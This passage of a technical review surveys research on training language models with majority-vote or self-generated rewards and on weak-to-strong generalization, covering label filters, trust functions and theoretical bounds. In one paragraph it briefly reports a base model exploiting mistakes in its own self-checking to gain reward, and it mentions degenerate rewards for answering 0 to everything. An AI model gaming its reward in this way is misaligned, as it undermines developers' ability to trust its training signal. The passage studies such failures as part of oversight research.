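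Pure sharpening would have left the majority answers unchanged and brought single answers closer to them. Here the majority answers got worse, even on kinds of chart the model hadn't trained on, so errors must have spread between questions. This is consistent with the batch account if the errors share a direction, which is plausible for charts because a model that misreads one scatter plot may well misread others in the same way. Of the kinds of chart the model trained on, scatter plots were the kind where its original majority answer was most often wrong. In two of the five runs, accuracy on them fell from between 20% and 32% to 6% or less. In the other three, which all used the same set of charts, it hardly changed.

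The share of wrong labels can't be the whole explanation. Before training, the model's majority answer was right on 70% of the charts overall. Wilson and colleagues' run improved the model even though the majority answer was right only about half as often in its first batch.

But the two experiments differ in more than their errors. Khanbayov and Kurban used supervised fine-tuning, which has no lucky hits because the model copies each wrong label. They also trained on the same 250 fixed labels three times. Huang and colleagues' gains show that supervised training on consensus answers can work, so the training method alone doesn't explain the different results either. It would be useful to fine-tune on the same charts with gold labels, and again with the same number of labels wrong at random. If accuracy held up in both, shared errors would be the likely cause.

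### Models that improve under meaningless rewards

Some of the gains from majority voting may have little to do with the votes. Shao and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for gold rewards, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

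One explanation is that the model had already seen the test. It could reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from the first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards lead the model to recall memorised answers. Another explanation is that clipping, which limits how much one update can change the model, favours behaviour the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open.

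The model's earlier training affects the outcome. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model, only five billion training tokens apart, on the same responses with the same random rewards. The outcomes differed, so the rewards can't have caused the difference.

This weakens the evidence from Zuo and colleagues and from Shafayat and colleagues, who both relied heavily on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But the votes seem to contribute to the gains. Llama-3.1-8B gained 15 points on MATH-500 from majority-vote training. On AIME 2025, where random rewards did little, Yan and colleagues found that majority-vote training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 4.6% to 16.8%. A random-reward run on the same model and test would be a better baseline than the untrained model.

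### Remedies for wrong majorities

The simplest protection against collapse is to stop training in time. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test they tried, so gold labels for 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to choose a good stopping point. They also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, judging difficulty by the size of the majority. The model kept improving for three passes and did about as well as one trained with gold labels on the full set. But like other agreement filters, this one leaves out the harder problems.

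Another option is to take all the labels from the original model and never update them. In Shafayat and colleagues' tests, this made training more stable and worked about as well. But Wilson and colleagues found that at step 20, the original model's labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but delivered only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for fresh labels. Both findings could hold, since old labels may slow useful learning, but they also remove the reward for answering 0 to everything.

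Yan and colleagues use an answer as the label only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. Even when no answer qualifies, their method penalises answers that are both rare and unusually uncertain. With 32 samples per question, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over five benchmarks from 41.6% to 49.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from AIME 2025 and a set of quantitative problems on which ordinary majority-vote training had broken down. A smaller Qwen model gained only 1.6 points on average. The method also doesn't filter out confident errors, since a wrong answer can easily get 37.5% of the votes.

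A second model's votes can outweigh errors that only the first one makes. He and colleagues list a method called RLCCF, in which several models vote and those with more consistent answers get more weight. But a model that consistently makes the same error also gets a large weight, and voting can't remove errors that the models share.

Checking answers with tools adds evidence from outside the vote. Liao and colleagues describe how, without this check, the loop rewards a popular wrong answer, which then gains votes each round, and how a tool check can correct it. Under the sharpening formula, correcting a narrow majority early changes which answer gains votes in later rounds.

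A model can also check its own work when checking is easier than solving. In a study by He and colleagues, models combined given numbers to reach a target and were rewarded according to their own verdicts on their solutions. Qwen3-1.7B, in a version trained to follow instructions, went from just over 60% to more than 80%. With the base version, which lacked that training, the verdicts became less accurate around step 200 as the model began to exploit mistakes in the checking, but their accuracy later recovered. A program that does the arithmetic doesn't make such mistakes or change as the model trains, but it is in effect an answer key, which many questions don't have.

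## Can a strong student correct a weak teacher when nothing is filtered out?

How much a filter helps depends on how well a student does when trained on all of its teacher's labels, including the wrong ones. In experiments with language models, such students usually beat their teachers but still repeat some of the teachers' errors. How many they repeat depends heavily on how easy the errors are to learn.

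### The experiments of 2023

Most later work follows the design of Burns and colleagues, in which a small model labels the training data for a larger one. They used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. They tested the design on 22 language tasks turned into yes/no questions, on chess puzzles, and on the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

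Students beat their teachers in nearly every pairing, but by very different amounts. On the language tasks, PGR was above 20% even when the gap between teacher and student was very wide, and often above 50% for the largest students. In chess, it could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but was near zero with the smallest teachers. Some chess students with much weaker teachers did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. On reward modelling, PGR was usually about 10%.

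The language results may overstate how well the method works, since the students were pretrained on a great deal of human text relevant to these tasks. Burns and colleagues therefore ran a test with images. AlexNet, an old image classifier, labelled 40,000 photographs, and the students were simple classifiers built on networks pretrained on unlabelled images. The teacher was right 56.6% of the time and the better student 64.2%. The same student trained on gold labels reached 74.9%, so the PGR was 42%. A student can therefore correct its teacher even if its pretraining included no human answers to the task.

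### How much of the error the student copies

A student can beat its teacher only by fitting the weak labels imperfectly. When the gap between teacher and student was wide, Burns and colleagues often saw the student's accuracy rise and then fall within its first pass through the data. The student was learning the teacher's recurring errors rather than memorising individual examples, since it had not yet seen any example twice.

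Stopping training when the student scored best on gold labels raised PGR by about 15 points on the language tasks and 5 on reward modelling. A developer without gold labels can't do this. Stopping when the student best matched the weak labels gave a PGR about 10 points lower on the language tasks than stopping by gold labels.

Students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which is possible only if the students repeated some of the teachers' errors. Larger students repeated fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models from limited data.

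Goel and colleagues measured the correction more directly, using 12 pairs of open-weight models on 15 of the same language tasks. On test questions that the teacher got wrong and a gold-trained student got right, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time and gave the teacher's wrong answer the other 28%. It may have known many of the right answers before training, when its average accuracy on all questions was 75.1%, compared with 79.2% for the teacher. Training raised the student's accuracy to 82.5% with weak labels and 86.3% with gold labels, which makes the PGR about 46%.

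### Letting the student overrule the label

Burns and colleagues' most successful change on the language tasks was to let the student's own opinion count. For a yes/no question, let *w* be the probability of "yes" in the teacher's label, and let *ŝ* be 1 if the student currently leans towards "yes" and 0 if it leans towards "no". The student then trains towards the mixture

$$(1-\lambda)\,w + \lambda\,\hat{s}$$

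The weight *λ* on the student's own answer rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Suppose the teacher's label gives "yes" an 80% chance, but one of the largest students leans towards "no". Once *λ* reaches 0.75, the target for "yes" is 0.25 × 80%, or 20%, so the student is trained towards "no" despite the teacher's label. The threshold for counting the student's answer as "yes" moves so that half of each batch falls on each side, which keeps the student from settling on one answer for every question.

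With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer errors. It slightly hurt smaller students. Like majority-vote training, it reinforces the answers the student already leans towards, so it helps only if the student is right more often than the labels it overrules.

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters teaching a Llama model of 8 billion. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where the models' scores left room for a difference. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of them, but the average improvement could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.135). This is compatible with Burns and colleagues' results, which suggest that the loss does little at this scale.

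EleutherAI also had the student relabel its training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels. It did this twice, with no consistent gain. Labels from simple classifiers trained on the strong model's internal activations generally did worse than the original weak labels.

### Equally accurate labels with different errors

Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of error while holding label accuracy fixed. In one set of tests, they trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for science questions. The teacher used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the teacher exactly. The student hardly improved on the teacher, and it agreed with the teacher far more often than the teacher was right.

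They then replaced the teacher's labels with gold labels, flipping enough of them at random to match the teacher's accuracy. The student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they randomly flipped some of the labels from a teacher that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as that teacher had been before the flips, so it had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

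On the language tasks, they made several sets of labels with the same accuracy as a real weak model by flipping different gold labels:

- a random selection
- those of the longest questions
- those of the shortest questions
- those on which a gold-trained strong model was least sure
- those on which the strong model was most confidently right

PGR varied greatly between these sets. With random flips, the student often kept improving throughout training. When the longest questions had the wrong labels, the student learned to copy the errors much faster than it did with a real weak teacher. This fits the measurements of error coherence in majority-vote training, where flips by response length ruined the direction of the update but random flips didn't.

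In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made the teacher trivial to copy by adding its verdict to every prompt, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from about 20% on the original tasks to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 80% to about 5%. The student had the same pretraining and labels as before, so prior knowledge of a subject doesn't protect a student from its teacher's errors when imitation is easy enough.

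Nobody would write the labels into the prompts on purpose, but a milder version could arise if users state their opinions and labellers tend to go along with them. A correctness filter wouldn't solve this, because the student could still predict every kept label by repeating the stated opinion.

### How neighbouring questions correct an error

Lang and colleagues give conditions under which a student must correct its teacher. They divide the questions into a covered set *S*, which the teacher labels, and an uncovered set *T*, which it doesn't. The teacher mislabels a share *α* of *S*. Each question has neighbours, such as paraphrases of a movie review. In the simplest version of the theory, a student is robust at a question if it gives all the neighbours the same answer. A more general version requires this only of most neighbours.

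The central condition is expansion, which means that groups of questions in one set have enough neighbours in another. For two sets *A* and *B*, every group *U* that makes up more than a share *q* of *B* must satisfy

$$P(\text{neighbours of } U \mid A) > c\,P(U \mid B)$$

If *c* is 0.8, a group that makes up half of *B* must have neighbours that make up more than 40% of *A*. The condition only has to hold for groups that correspond to the mistakes, or the right answers, of some possible student.

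For pseudolabel correction, the correctly labelled questions need enough neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones. Let *d* be the share of covered questions on which the student disagrees with its labels, and *r*<sub>*S*</sub> the share on which it isn't robust. If *d*, *r*<sub>*S*</sub> and *q* are small enough and *α* is below one half, the student's true error on the covered set satisfies

$$e_S \le d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,r_S$$

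Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, the student disagrees with 8% of all labels, *c* is 0.8 and *r*<sub>*S*</sub> is 2%. The student's error is then at most 8% − 2% + 0.5% = 6.5%, so it must be more accurate than its teacher. Without expansion, the bound would be 18%, the sum of *d* and *α*.

For coverage expansion, the uncovered questions need enough neighbours among both the rightly and the wrongly labelled ones. With *c* and *q* now describing those links, and *r*<sub>*T*</sub> the share of uncovered questions on which the student isn't robust, the bound is

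$$e_T \le \max\left(q,\ \frac{d - c\alpha}{c(1-2\alpha)}\right) + \left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\right) r_T$$

If *c* is 0.5, *q* and *r*<sub>*T*</sub> are both 2%, and the other values stay the same, this gives 7.5% + 2.25%, or about 10%. The student never saw a label for any of these questions.

Lang and colleagues tested both bounds on movie reviews, using the two keyword rules as the teacher and a linear classifier on sentence representations as the student. The table gives the student's worst error across five training runs, next to slightly tighter versions of the bounds.

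| Reviews | Teacher's error, covered | Student's error, covered | Bound | Student's error, uncovered | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 5% | 16% | 37% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 37% | 29% | 33% |

The student corrected its teacher on the negative reviews, where the measured *c* between correctly and incorrectly labelled reviews was 0.85, but not on the positive ones, where it was 0.50. The theory predicts this, but two classes in one dataset are weak evidence. Finding the group with the fewest neighbours is computationally intractable, so Lang and colleagues estimated *c* with a rough search, and the true values may be lower.

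### What changes when a filter removes the wrong labels

A perfect correctness filter moves every wrongly labelled question from the covered set to the uncovered one, so *α* becomes zero. The first bound then reduces to *e*<sub>*S*</sub> ≤ *d*, which is trivial because all the remaining labels are correct, leaving the student nothing to correct. Its success on the uncovered questions depends entirely on coverage expansion.

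The second bound assumes that some labels are wrong, but the case without errors has a short argument of its own. Take the uncovered questions that the student gets wrong and on which it is robust. It gives the same wrong answer to their neighbours in the kept set. The theory compares only questions with the same true answer, so those neighbours are mistakes too. If the group makes up more than a share *q* of the uncovered set, its neighbours make up more than *c* times the group's share, and that can't exceed the student's error on the kept set. Therefore

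$$e_T \le \max\left(q,\ \frac{e_S}{c}\right) + r_T$$

With the same *c*, *q* and *r*<sub>*T*</sub> as before, a student with a 1% error on the kept set gets at most 4% of the missing questions wrong.

This guarantee is weak for an isolated blind spot. In the earlier pool of 1,000 questions, the filter removed 180, including 50 inequalities. If the inequalities have no neighbours in the kept set, expansion can hold only for groups larger than theirs, so *q* must be at least 50/180, or 28%. A student could then get all 50 wrong without violating the bound.

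Whether a blind spot is isolated depends on the student as well as the questions. The inequality −2*x* < 6 has the same solution as 2*x* > −6, which the teacher can solve without reversing a sign. If the student treats the two forms alike, what it learns from the second carries over to the first. (The theory covers classification, so this is only an analogy.)

The links between the teacher's right and wrong answers matter with or without a filter. If nothing is filtered out, the correct labels on neighbouring questions have to outweigh the wrong labels. A perfect filter removes the wrong labels, so on this account it should help, but how much depends on what the student would have done with them.

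### When disagreement with the teacher measures the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the student's improvement to how badly it fits its labels. They call the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels the misfit, and prove that

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit}$$

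If the teacher's average squared error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6. The proof is geometric. Of all the functions the student can learn, training selects the one nearest the teacher, and the truth is also one of those functions. So the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90°. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth (the teacher's error) is at least the squared distance from student to teacher (the misfit) plus the squared distance from student to truth (the student's error).

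The theorem applies to predicting numbers with squared error, not to classification. It requires the set of learnable functions to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. This holds, for example, when developers train only a network's last linear layer. The set must also contain the true function, and the student must find the best possible fit on the test's distribution of questions. A second version allows for a limited sample and a student that can only approximate the true function, but it adds error terms.

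In experiments on predicting the properties of molecules, the student's gain over the teacher closely followed the misfit, though the extra terms still mattered. On one dataset, Charikar and colleagues trained students on labels from eight teachers. Errors were a little over 1, and every student's error was between 0.04 and 0.17 above the teacher's error minus the misfit. When they swapped the roles in a synthetic test, so that the better model taught the worse one, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost.

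The misfit reveals little if the student may be unable to represent the truth. Li and Cai construct two worlds with the same teacher labels, the same student and the same misfit of 1, but different truths. The student's error is higher than the teacher's in one world (4.25 versus 3.25) and lower in the other (8.25 versus 11.25). A developer therefore needs some gold labels to determine whether training on the weak labels helped, however much unlabelled data is available.

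After a perfect correctness filter, the teacher's error on the kept set is zero. A student that can represent the truth can fit those labels exactly, so the misfit between student and teacher is also zero, and the theorem implies only that the student's error there is zero. It doesn't cover the questions the filter removed, because all three quantities are defined on the training distribution. A developer who had used the misfit to choose between students could no longer do so.

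### What stops a student from copying

Theorists have since proposed several reasons why a student might fail to copy its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups the earlier explanations by whether they give the student greater capacity, stronger regularization (a penalty on complicated solutions) or early stopping. It then considers a linear student with none of these advantages, which has the same capacity as its teacher and trains until it fits every label. With only *m* labels, the student's solution lies in an *m*-dimensional space, which may not contain the teacher's solution.

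In theory, a student can be much more accurate than its teacher. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study two-layer networks with a random first layer. For one family of simple targets, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error tenfold cuts the student's a hundredfold. With other targets or stopping times, the gain is smaller or absent. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a result by Wu and Sahai for another simple model, where students go from generalizing well to guessing at random as the conditions change.

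Two papers reach different conclusions about whether a student can correct a teacher's blind spots by supplying something the teacher lacks altogether. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that it can't in a model of linear regression. The student suppresses the teacher's noise, but a feature missing from the teacher limits the student's performance, because fitting the labels forces the student to discard information it could have learned. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) find that it can in a nonlinear model. Their student learns easy features from the teacher and gets the hard ones, which the teacher can't capture, from its own broader pretraining. The results most likely differ because Moniri and Hassani's student brings useful knowledge to the task.

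Pretraining has its own biases, however. According to *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), briefly training a pretrained model on weak labels doesn't in general lead to the truth, even with unlimited data, because combining a biased model with biased labels usually gives a biased result.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines features that correlate with the right answer only because some groups are over-represented in the data. It reports consistent gains from retraining the student on the examples the student is most confident about, using a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. Burns and colleagues had found no improvement from the same loss on its own, so the choice of examples may matter more than the loss.

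The highest PGR so far comes from Wen and colleagues. Two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods for predicting which chat responses people prefer, and reached a PGR of 23%. A team of nine AI agents reached 97% in five more days. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 78%, discards no labels. It prompts the untrained strong model for its preference in several ways and estimates how reliable each weak label is. It then combines the label with the strong model's preference by Bayes' rule, so that preference determines the result when the weak label looks unreliable.

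The 97% probably overstates what a developer could expect on a new task. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set partly served as tuning data. Their best method also worked on maths and code. Another worked only on maths, because it relied on the strong model's initial predictions, which were much worse for code.

Wen and colleagues tried the Bayesian method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and it gained half a point, which is within the noise. The model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels, although the researchers suspect that asking for them in a better way would have helped. Methods like this can correct a teacher only where the student already has a better answer, so they offer little help with errors that the two share.

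## What weak-to-strong experiments with filtered labels found

A strong student usually learns more from the labels its weak teacher probably got right than from all of the teacher's labels, and sometimes it learns as much as it would from gold labels. Most experimenters report only an average over the whole test, so it is less clear how such a student does on the questions the teacher gets wrong.

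### Training on what smaller models get right

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested how removing hard questions from the training data affects a student when every remaining label is correct. They defined a question's difficulty as the smallest model size at which that model and every larger one answered it correctly. For example, if the second of four models got a question wrong and the others got it right, its difficulty was the size of the third. They trained students with gold labels on only the questions up to a chosen difficulty. Every training set was the same size and every student took the same unfiltered test, so only the difficulty of the training questions varied.

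With the cutoff at the teacher's size, this selection is nearly a perfect correctness filter, though slightly stricter because larger models must also get the question right. Accuracy generally rose as the cutoff let in harder questions, so such a filter tends to lower accuracy even when it makes no mistakes. Large students often did well even after training only on easy questions. Small students got worse once the questions became too hard for them to fit.

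The experimenters scored these students only on the whole test, so it is unclear whether the students that trained on easy questions failed the hard ones or did slightly worse on everything.

In a related test, GPT-4 ranked the questions by difficulty, and students trained with gold labels on the easiest 30% or 50%. This worked very well, but the ranking was rough. GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard, although the extra context can make them easier for a small model. Burns and colleagues point out that noise in the ranking may have improved the result, because it put some hard questions in the "easy" set.

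Their chess experiment does separate easy puzzles from hard ones, using ratings from the website Lichess that are based on how well people do on each puzzle. Students trained on the correct moves for puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300, usually 50,000 of them, and then took a separate test on puzzles rated above 2000. This training raised average accuracy above that of the same model without fine-tuning, and the improvement often reached puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2000, the students did about the same as the model without fine-tuning or slightly worse, which is not visible in the average alone.

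### Keeping the most confident labels

Burns and colleagues also tried a filter that needs no gold labels. They kept the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the teacher was most confident. In both language tasks and chess, this helped when the teacher's labels were only about 60% accurate, but stopped helping when they were about 70% to 80% accurate.

The teacher's confidence predicted its accuracy fairly well, so the kept labels were probably much cleaner. But the filter also discarded at least 80% of the data, and the examples it kept were probably easier. The better the original labels are, the less filtering can improve them to make up for those losses. The experiment doesn't show whether losing data or losing harder examples mattered more, and the method hadn't been carefully tuned.

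### Trust functions

Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the teacher's confidence with a trust function, a small neural network that reads the teacher's internal activations and predicts whether its answer is right. The method works as follows:

1. The teacher answers questions from a source dataset with gold labels, and the developer marks each answer right or wrong.
2. The developer records the activations in the teacher's last layer at the final token of each answer, and trains the small network to predict the mark from them.
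3. The teacher answers the target questions, which have no gold labels, and the network gives each answer a score between 0 and 1.
4. The student trains on the answers with the highest scores.

In a chess test, the network scored a right answer from the teacher above a wrong one 96% of the time. This fell to 74% when the network read the last token of the question instead, before the teacher had answered, so the network does more than recognise easy questions.

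The filter needs gold labels from a closely related source. A filter trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 56% of the time, barely better than chance. When applied to chess, a filter trained on 1,000 labelled puzzles reached 84%, and one trained on 50,000 reached 96%. Each chess student also trained on 50,000 puzzles, so a developer with that many gold labels could have trained the student on them instead.

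Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used gold labels to decide how many examples to keep. For multiple-choice questions, they kept as many examples as the teacher had answered target questions correctly, up to 2,000. They trained the gold-label students on the same number of examples. Matching those students is therefore easier than matching students trained on gold labels for the whole pool.

A developer without those labels could use a rule they propose, which needs only a small gold-labelled sample from the target. If *n* examples in the sample score above a threshold and a share *r̂* of them is wrong, the true error rate above that threshold is at most

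$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability 1 − *δ*. In their chess example, the developer tolerates 10% wrong labels and sets *δ* to 0.1. The chosen cutoff let through about 474 of 3,000 sample puzzles, which makes the second term 4.9 points, so at most 5.1% of those could be wrong. The guarantee is for one threshold fixed in advance, and no threshold passed once they allowed for having tried 3,000.

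The table gives accuracy in all three domains, mostly for the largest students. "Random" means the teacher's labels on randomly chosen questions. World knowledge accuracy is an average over five multiple-choice tests.

| Test | Teacher | Student | Untrained | Random | Filtered | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | OLMo2-1B, 43.1% | OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| World knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B, 52.6% | Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
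| AIME | Qwen3-1.7B, 4.3% | Qwen3-4B | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| MATH-500 | Gemma3-1B, 43.5% | Llama3.1-8B | 45.8% | 43.0% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| Chess | OLMo2-1B, 28.5% | OLMo2-13B | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess | Qwen3-0.6B, 6.9% | Qwen3-14B | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

Students trained on filtered labels did significantly better than students trained on gold labels in five of the 21 teacher-student pairs, significantly worse in seven, and about the same in nine.

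Some of the world-knowledge results look too good. The filter ranked a right answer above a wrong one more than 99% of the time on OpenBookQA and the two parts of ARC, compared with 69% to 85% on the other two tests, SciQ and SocialIQA. The likely reason is overlap between the network's training data and the questions it filtered. The training set distributed with MMLU, the source dataset here, has about 100,000 questions, including training questions from ARC and OpenBookQA. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe a source of that size, so the network may have trained on the correct answers to questions it later filtered.

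About four-fifths of the OLMo2-13B student's advantage over random labels came from OpenBookQA. On SciQ and SocialIQA, even gold labels beat random ones by an average of only 1.4 points across the eight students, and filtered labels beat them by nearly as much, 1.3 points.

The same experiments tested an agreement filter, which kept the questions that two weak teachers answered the same way. It helped the larger OLMo2 students, but the three largest Qwen3 students did worse with it than with random labels. The 14B student, for example, scored 85.1% with the filter and 86.0% with random labels.

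In chess, the larger OLMo2 students still did worse with filtered labels than with gold labels. The 7B student scored 41.2% with filtered labels and 52.9% with gold labels, and the 13B student's gap was no smaller. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute this to the OLMo2 models being less reliable at chess. Wrong labels are unlikely to be the main cause, because 93% of the filtered labels were right, compared with 95% for Qwen3. The filter may instead have removed the puzzles that a large student could learn most from.

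Their measure of success, "recovery", makes this gap look smaller than PGR does. The 13B student's recovery was 76%, but its PGR was 50%. Recovery is measured from the untrained student's score, which was zero in chess because the student rarely wrote a valid move. Much of the gain in chess therefore came from learning to give an answer at all. Training on random labels from a teacher that solved 6.9% of the puzzles raised the Qwen3-14B student's score to 38.1%.

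### What an average reveals about the teacher's failures

Uzunoğlu and colleagues didn't score the students separately on questions the teacher gets wrong, but their averages set limits on that score. If the teacher's accuracy is *a* and the student's is *s*, the student's accuracy *f* on the teacher's failures satisfies

$$\frac{s-a}{1-a} \;\le\; f \;\le\; \frac{s}{1-a}$$

The lower limit assumes that the student got every question right that the teacher got right, and the upper limit assumes that it got none of those questions right.

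The limits are close together on AIME, where the teacher was right only 4.3% of the time. Before training, the Qwen3-4B student solved at most 11.4% of the problems the teacher failed. After training on filtered labels, it solved at least 18.5% of them, so it must have improved on these problems.

The student trained mostly on easy problems. Of the problems the filter kept, 57% came from the easiest of five difficulty levels and 12% from the hardest two, compared with 12% and 67% in the full pool. The filter explains only part of the student's success on problems the teacher failed, because students trained on random labels also solved at least 16.0% of them. Qwen models can also improve at mathematics when trained with meaningless rewards. The Llama result is therefore useful, because random labels made the Llama student worse and filtered labels made it better.

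The limits are much wider when the teacher is more accurate. After filtered training, the Llama student's accuracy on the MATH-500 problems its teacher got wrong could be anywhere from 13% to 90%. For the OLMo2-13B chess student, the range is 18% to 58%. Even the AIME result is about hard problems in general, and a student could improve on those while still sharing a particular misconception with its teacher.

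### Cleaner labels or easier questions

Filtering left cleaner labels, but it also shifted the data toward puzzles with lower ratings. To separate the two effects, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained Qwen3 students on several sets of 50,000 puzzles.

| Puzzles | Moves | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Teacher's | 22.1% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Random, with the filter's mix of ratings | Teacher's | 24.8% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 35.9% |
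| Filtered | Teacher's | 25.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Filtered | Gold | 24.8% | 35.3% | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| Random | Gold | 23.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 39.9% |

Matching the filter's mix of ratings gave the 1.7B student most of the filter's benefit and the 4B student about a third of it. It made the two larger students worse. So easier puzzles can't explain why the filter helped large students. (The control may even overstate the effect of difficulty, since a teacher probably makes fewer mistakes on easier puzzles.)

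In the relabelling test, the students trained on the filtered puzzles with the official answers (the gold labels) in place of the teacher's moves. This changed only 4.7% of the labels and made all four students slightly worse. The chess engine Stockfish rated many of the teacher's "wrong" moves above the official answers, so some of the gold labels were probably wrong.

The last two rows both use gold labels, so they differ only in the choice of questions. The 1.7B and 14B students did better with the filtered puzzles, and the other two did slightly worse. Removing most of the puzzles the teacher gets wrong therefore lowered results by at most one point on average.

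This seems to conflict with the difficulty cutoffs, where leaving out hard questions usually lowered accuracy. One possible reason is that a trust function removes less. It keeps any hard puzzle the teacher happens to solve with a high score, whereas the strictest cutoff keeps only questions every model gets right. The trust function also selects for something other than the official rating, since ratings alone didn't help the larger students. Running the same relabelling test on the OLMo2 students would show whether missing puzzles explain their 12- and 13-point gaps.

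Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest that the filter may also have worked by making training more stable, because the updates from the filtered examples pointed in more similar directions than those from other sets. But similar updates aren't necessarily a good sign, since a set that covers fewer kinds of puzzle could also produce them.

### A chain of students

If a student trained on filtered labels outperforms its teacher, it can become the next teacher. Uzunoğlu and colleagues built a chain of such students in chess, starting with Qwen3-0.6B and ending with Qwen3-14B. The final student scored 48.2%. The same model scored 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest teacher's filtered labels, 46.1% when the 8B model taught it in one step, and 39.1% at the end of a chain without filtering.

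A chain like this could gradually reduce a blind spot, because a puzzle that the first teacher fails can enter the training data once one of the students has learned to solve it. The scores are averages, so they don't show whether this happened. Each new teacher needs its own trust function, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose chess partly because it has enough gold-labelled puzzles for that.

### Trading purity against coverage

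*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured what an agreement filter removes. The weak teacher wrote ten solutions to each maths problem, and a problem was kept if enough of the solutions gave the same answer. As the agreement threshold rose, the labels became more accurate, but the remaining problems became easier. Their average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. The student's accuracy rose at first as the threshold increased, then fell.

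After training on the kept problems, the student wrote several solutions to each discarded problem and recovered the problems on which its answers mostly agreed. A fresh copy of the strong model then trained on the kept and recovered problems together. With Llama 3 8B teaching Llama 3 70B, accuracy on GSM8K was 75.2% with all of the teacher's labels, 80.3% with the filter and 81.5% with the recovered problems added. Adding the student's answers without checking their agreement never helped.

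Those figures come from the best of several thresholds. Performance gap recovered (PGR) on GSM8K rose from 7% to about 120%, but the teacher and the gold-trained student were less than six percentage points apart in accuracy, so each point of accuracy corresponded to 18 points of PGR. On MATH, recovering the discarded problems raised accuracy from 34.0% to 35.2%, a difference of six problems on a 500-problem test.

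The second step recovers problems on which the teacher's answers varied, but it leaves in the teacher's consistent errors, which pass the first filter. Shi and colleagues report only average accuracy on each test, so their results don't show how the student did on either kind of problem.

Another approach is to keep every question and change the label. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) used gold labels from another dataset to train a classifier that predicts whether the student already knows the answer. If the predicted chance is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the teacher's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

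With a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model teaching a 14-billion-parameter one, the method raised accuracy by about 2.5 points on each of three tests compared with ordinary training on weak labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) rose from 45% to 71% on science questions and by a similar amount on the other two tests. The method protects what the student knows from the teacher's errors, but where the student doesn't know the answer, it still learns mostly from the teacher, including in the teacher's blind spots. Hao Lang and colleagues didn't measure accuracy on those questions.

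The classifier may also be detecting something other than knowledge. Each question in these tests comes with a proposed answer for the student to accept or reject. In the six printed examples, the classifier gives 99.6% to each of the three correct proposed answers and about 13% to each of the three incorrect ones.

*Weak-to-strong Generalization via Formative Learning from Student Demonstrations & Teacher Evaluation* has the student write the answers and the teacher only evaluate them. This reportedly works better than existing methods and is less affected by unreliable feedback. The student can still inherit errors in the teacher's evaluations.

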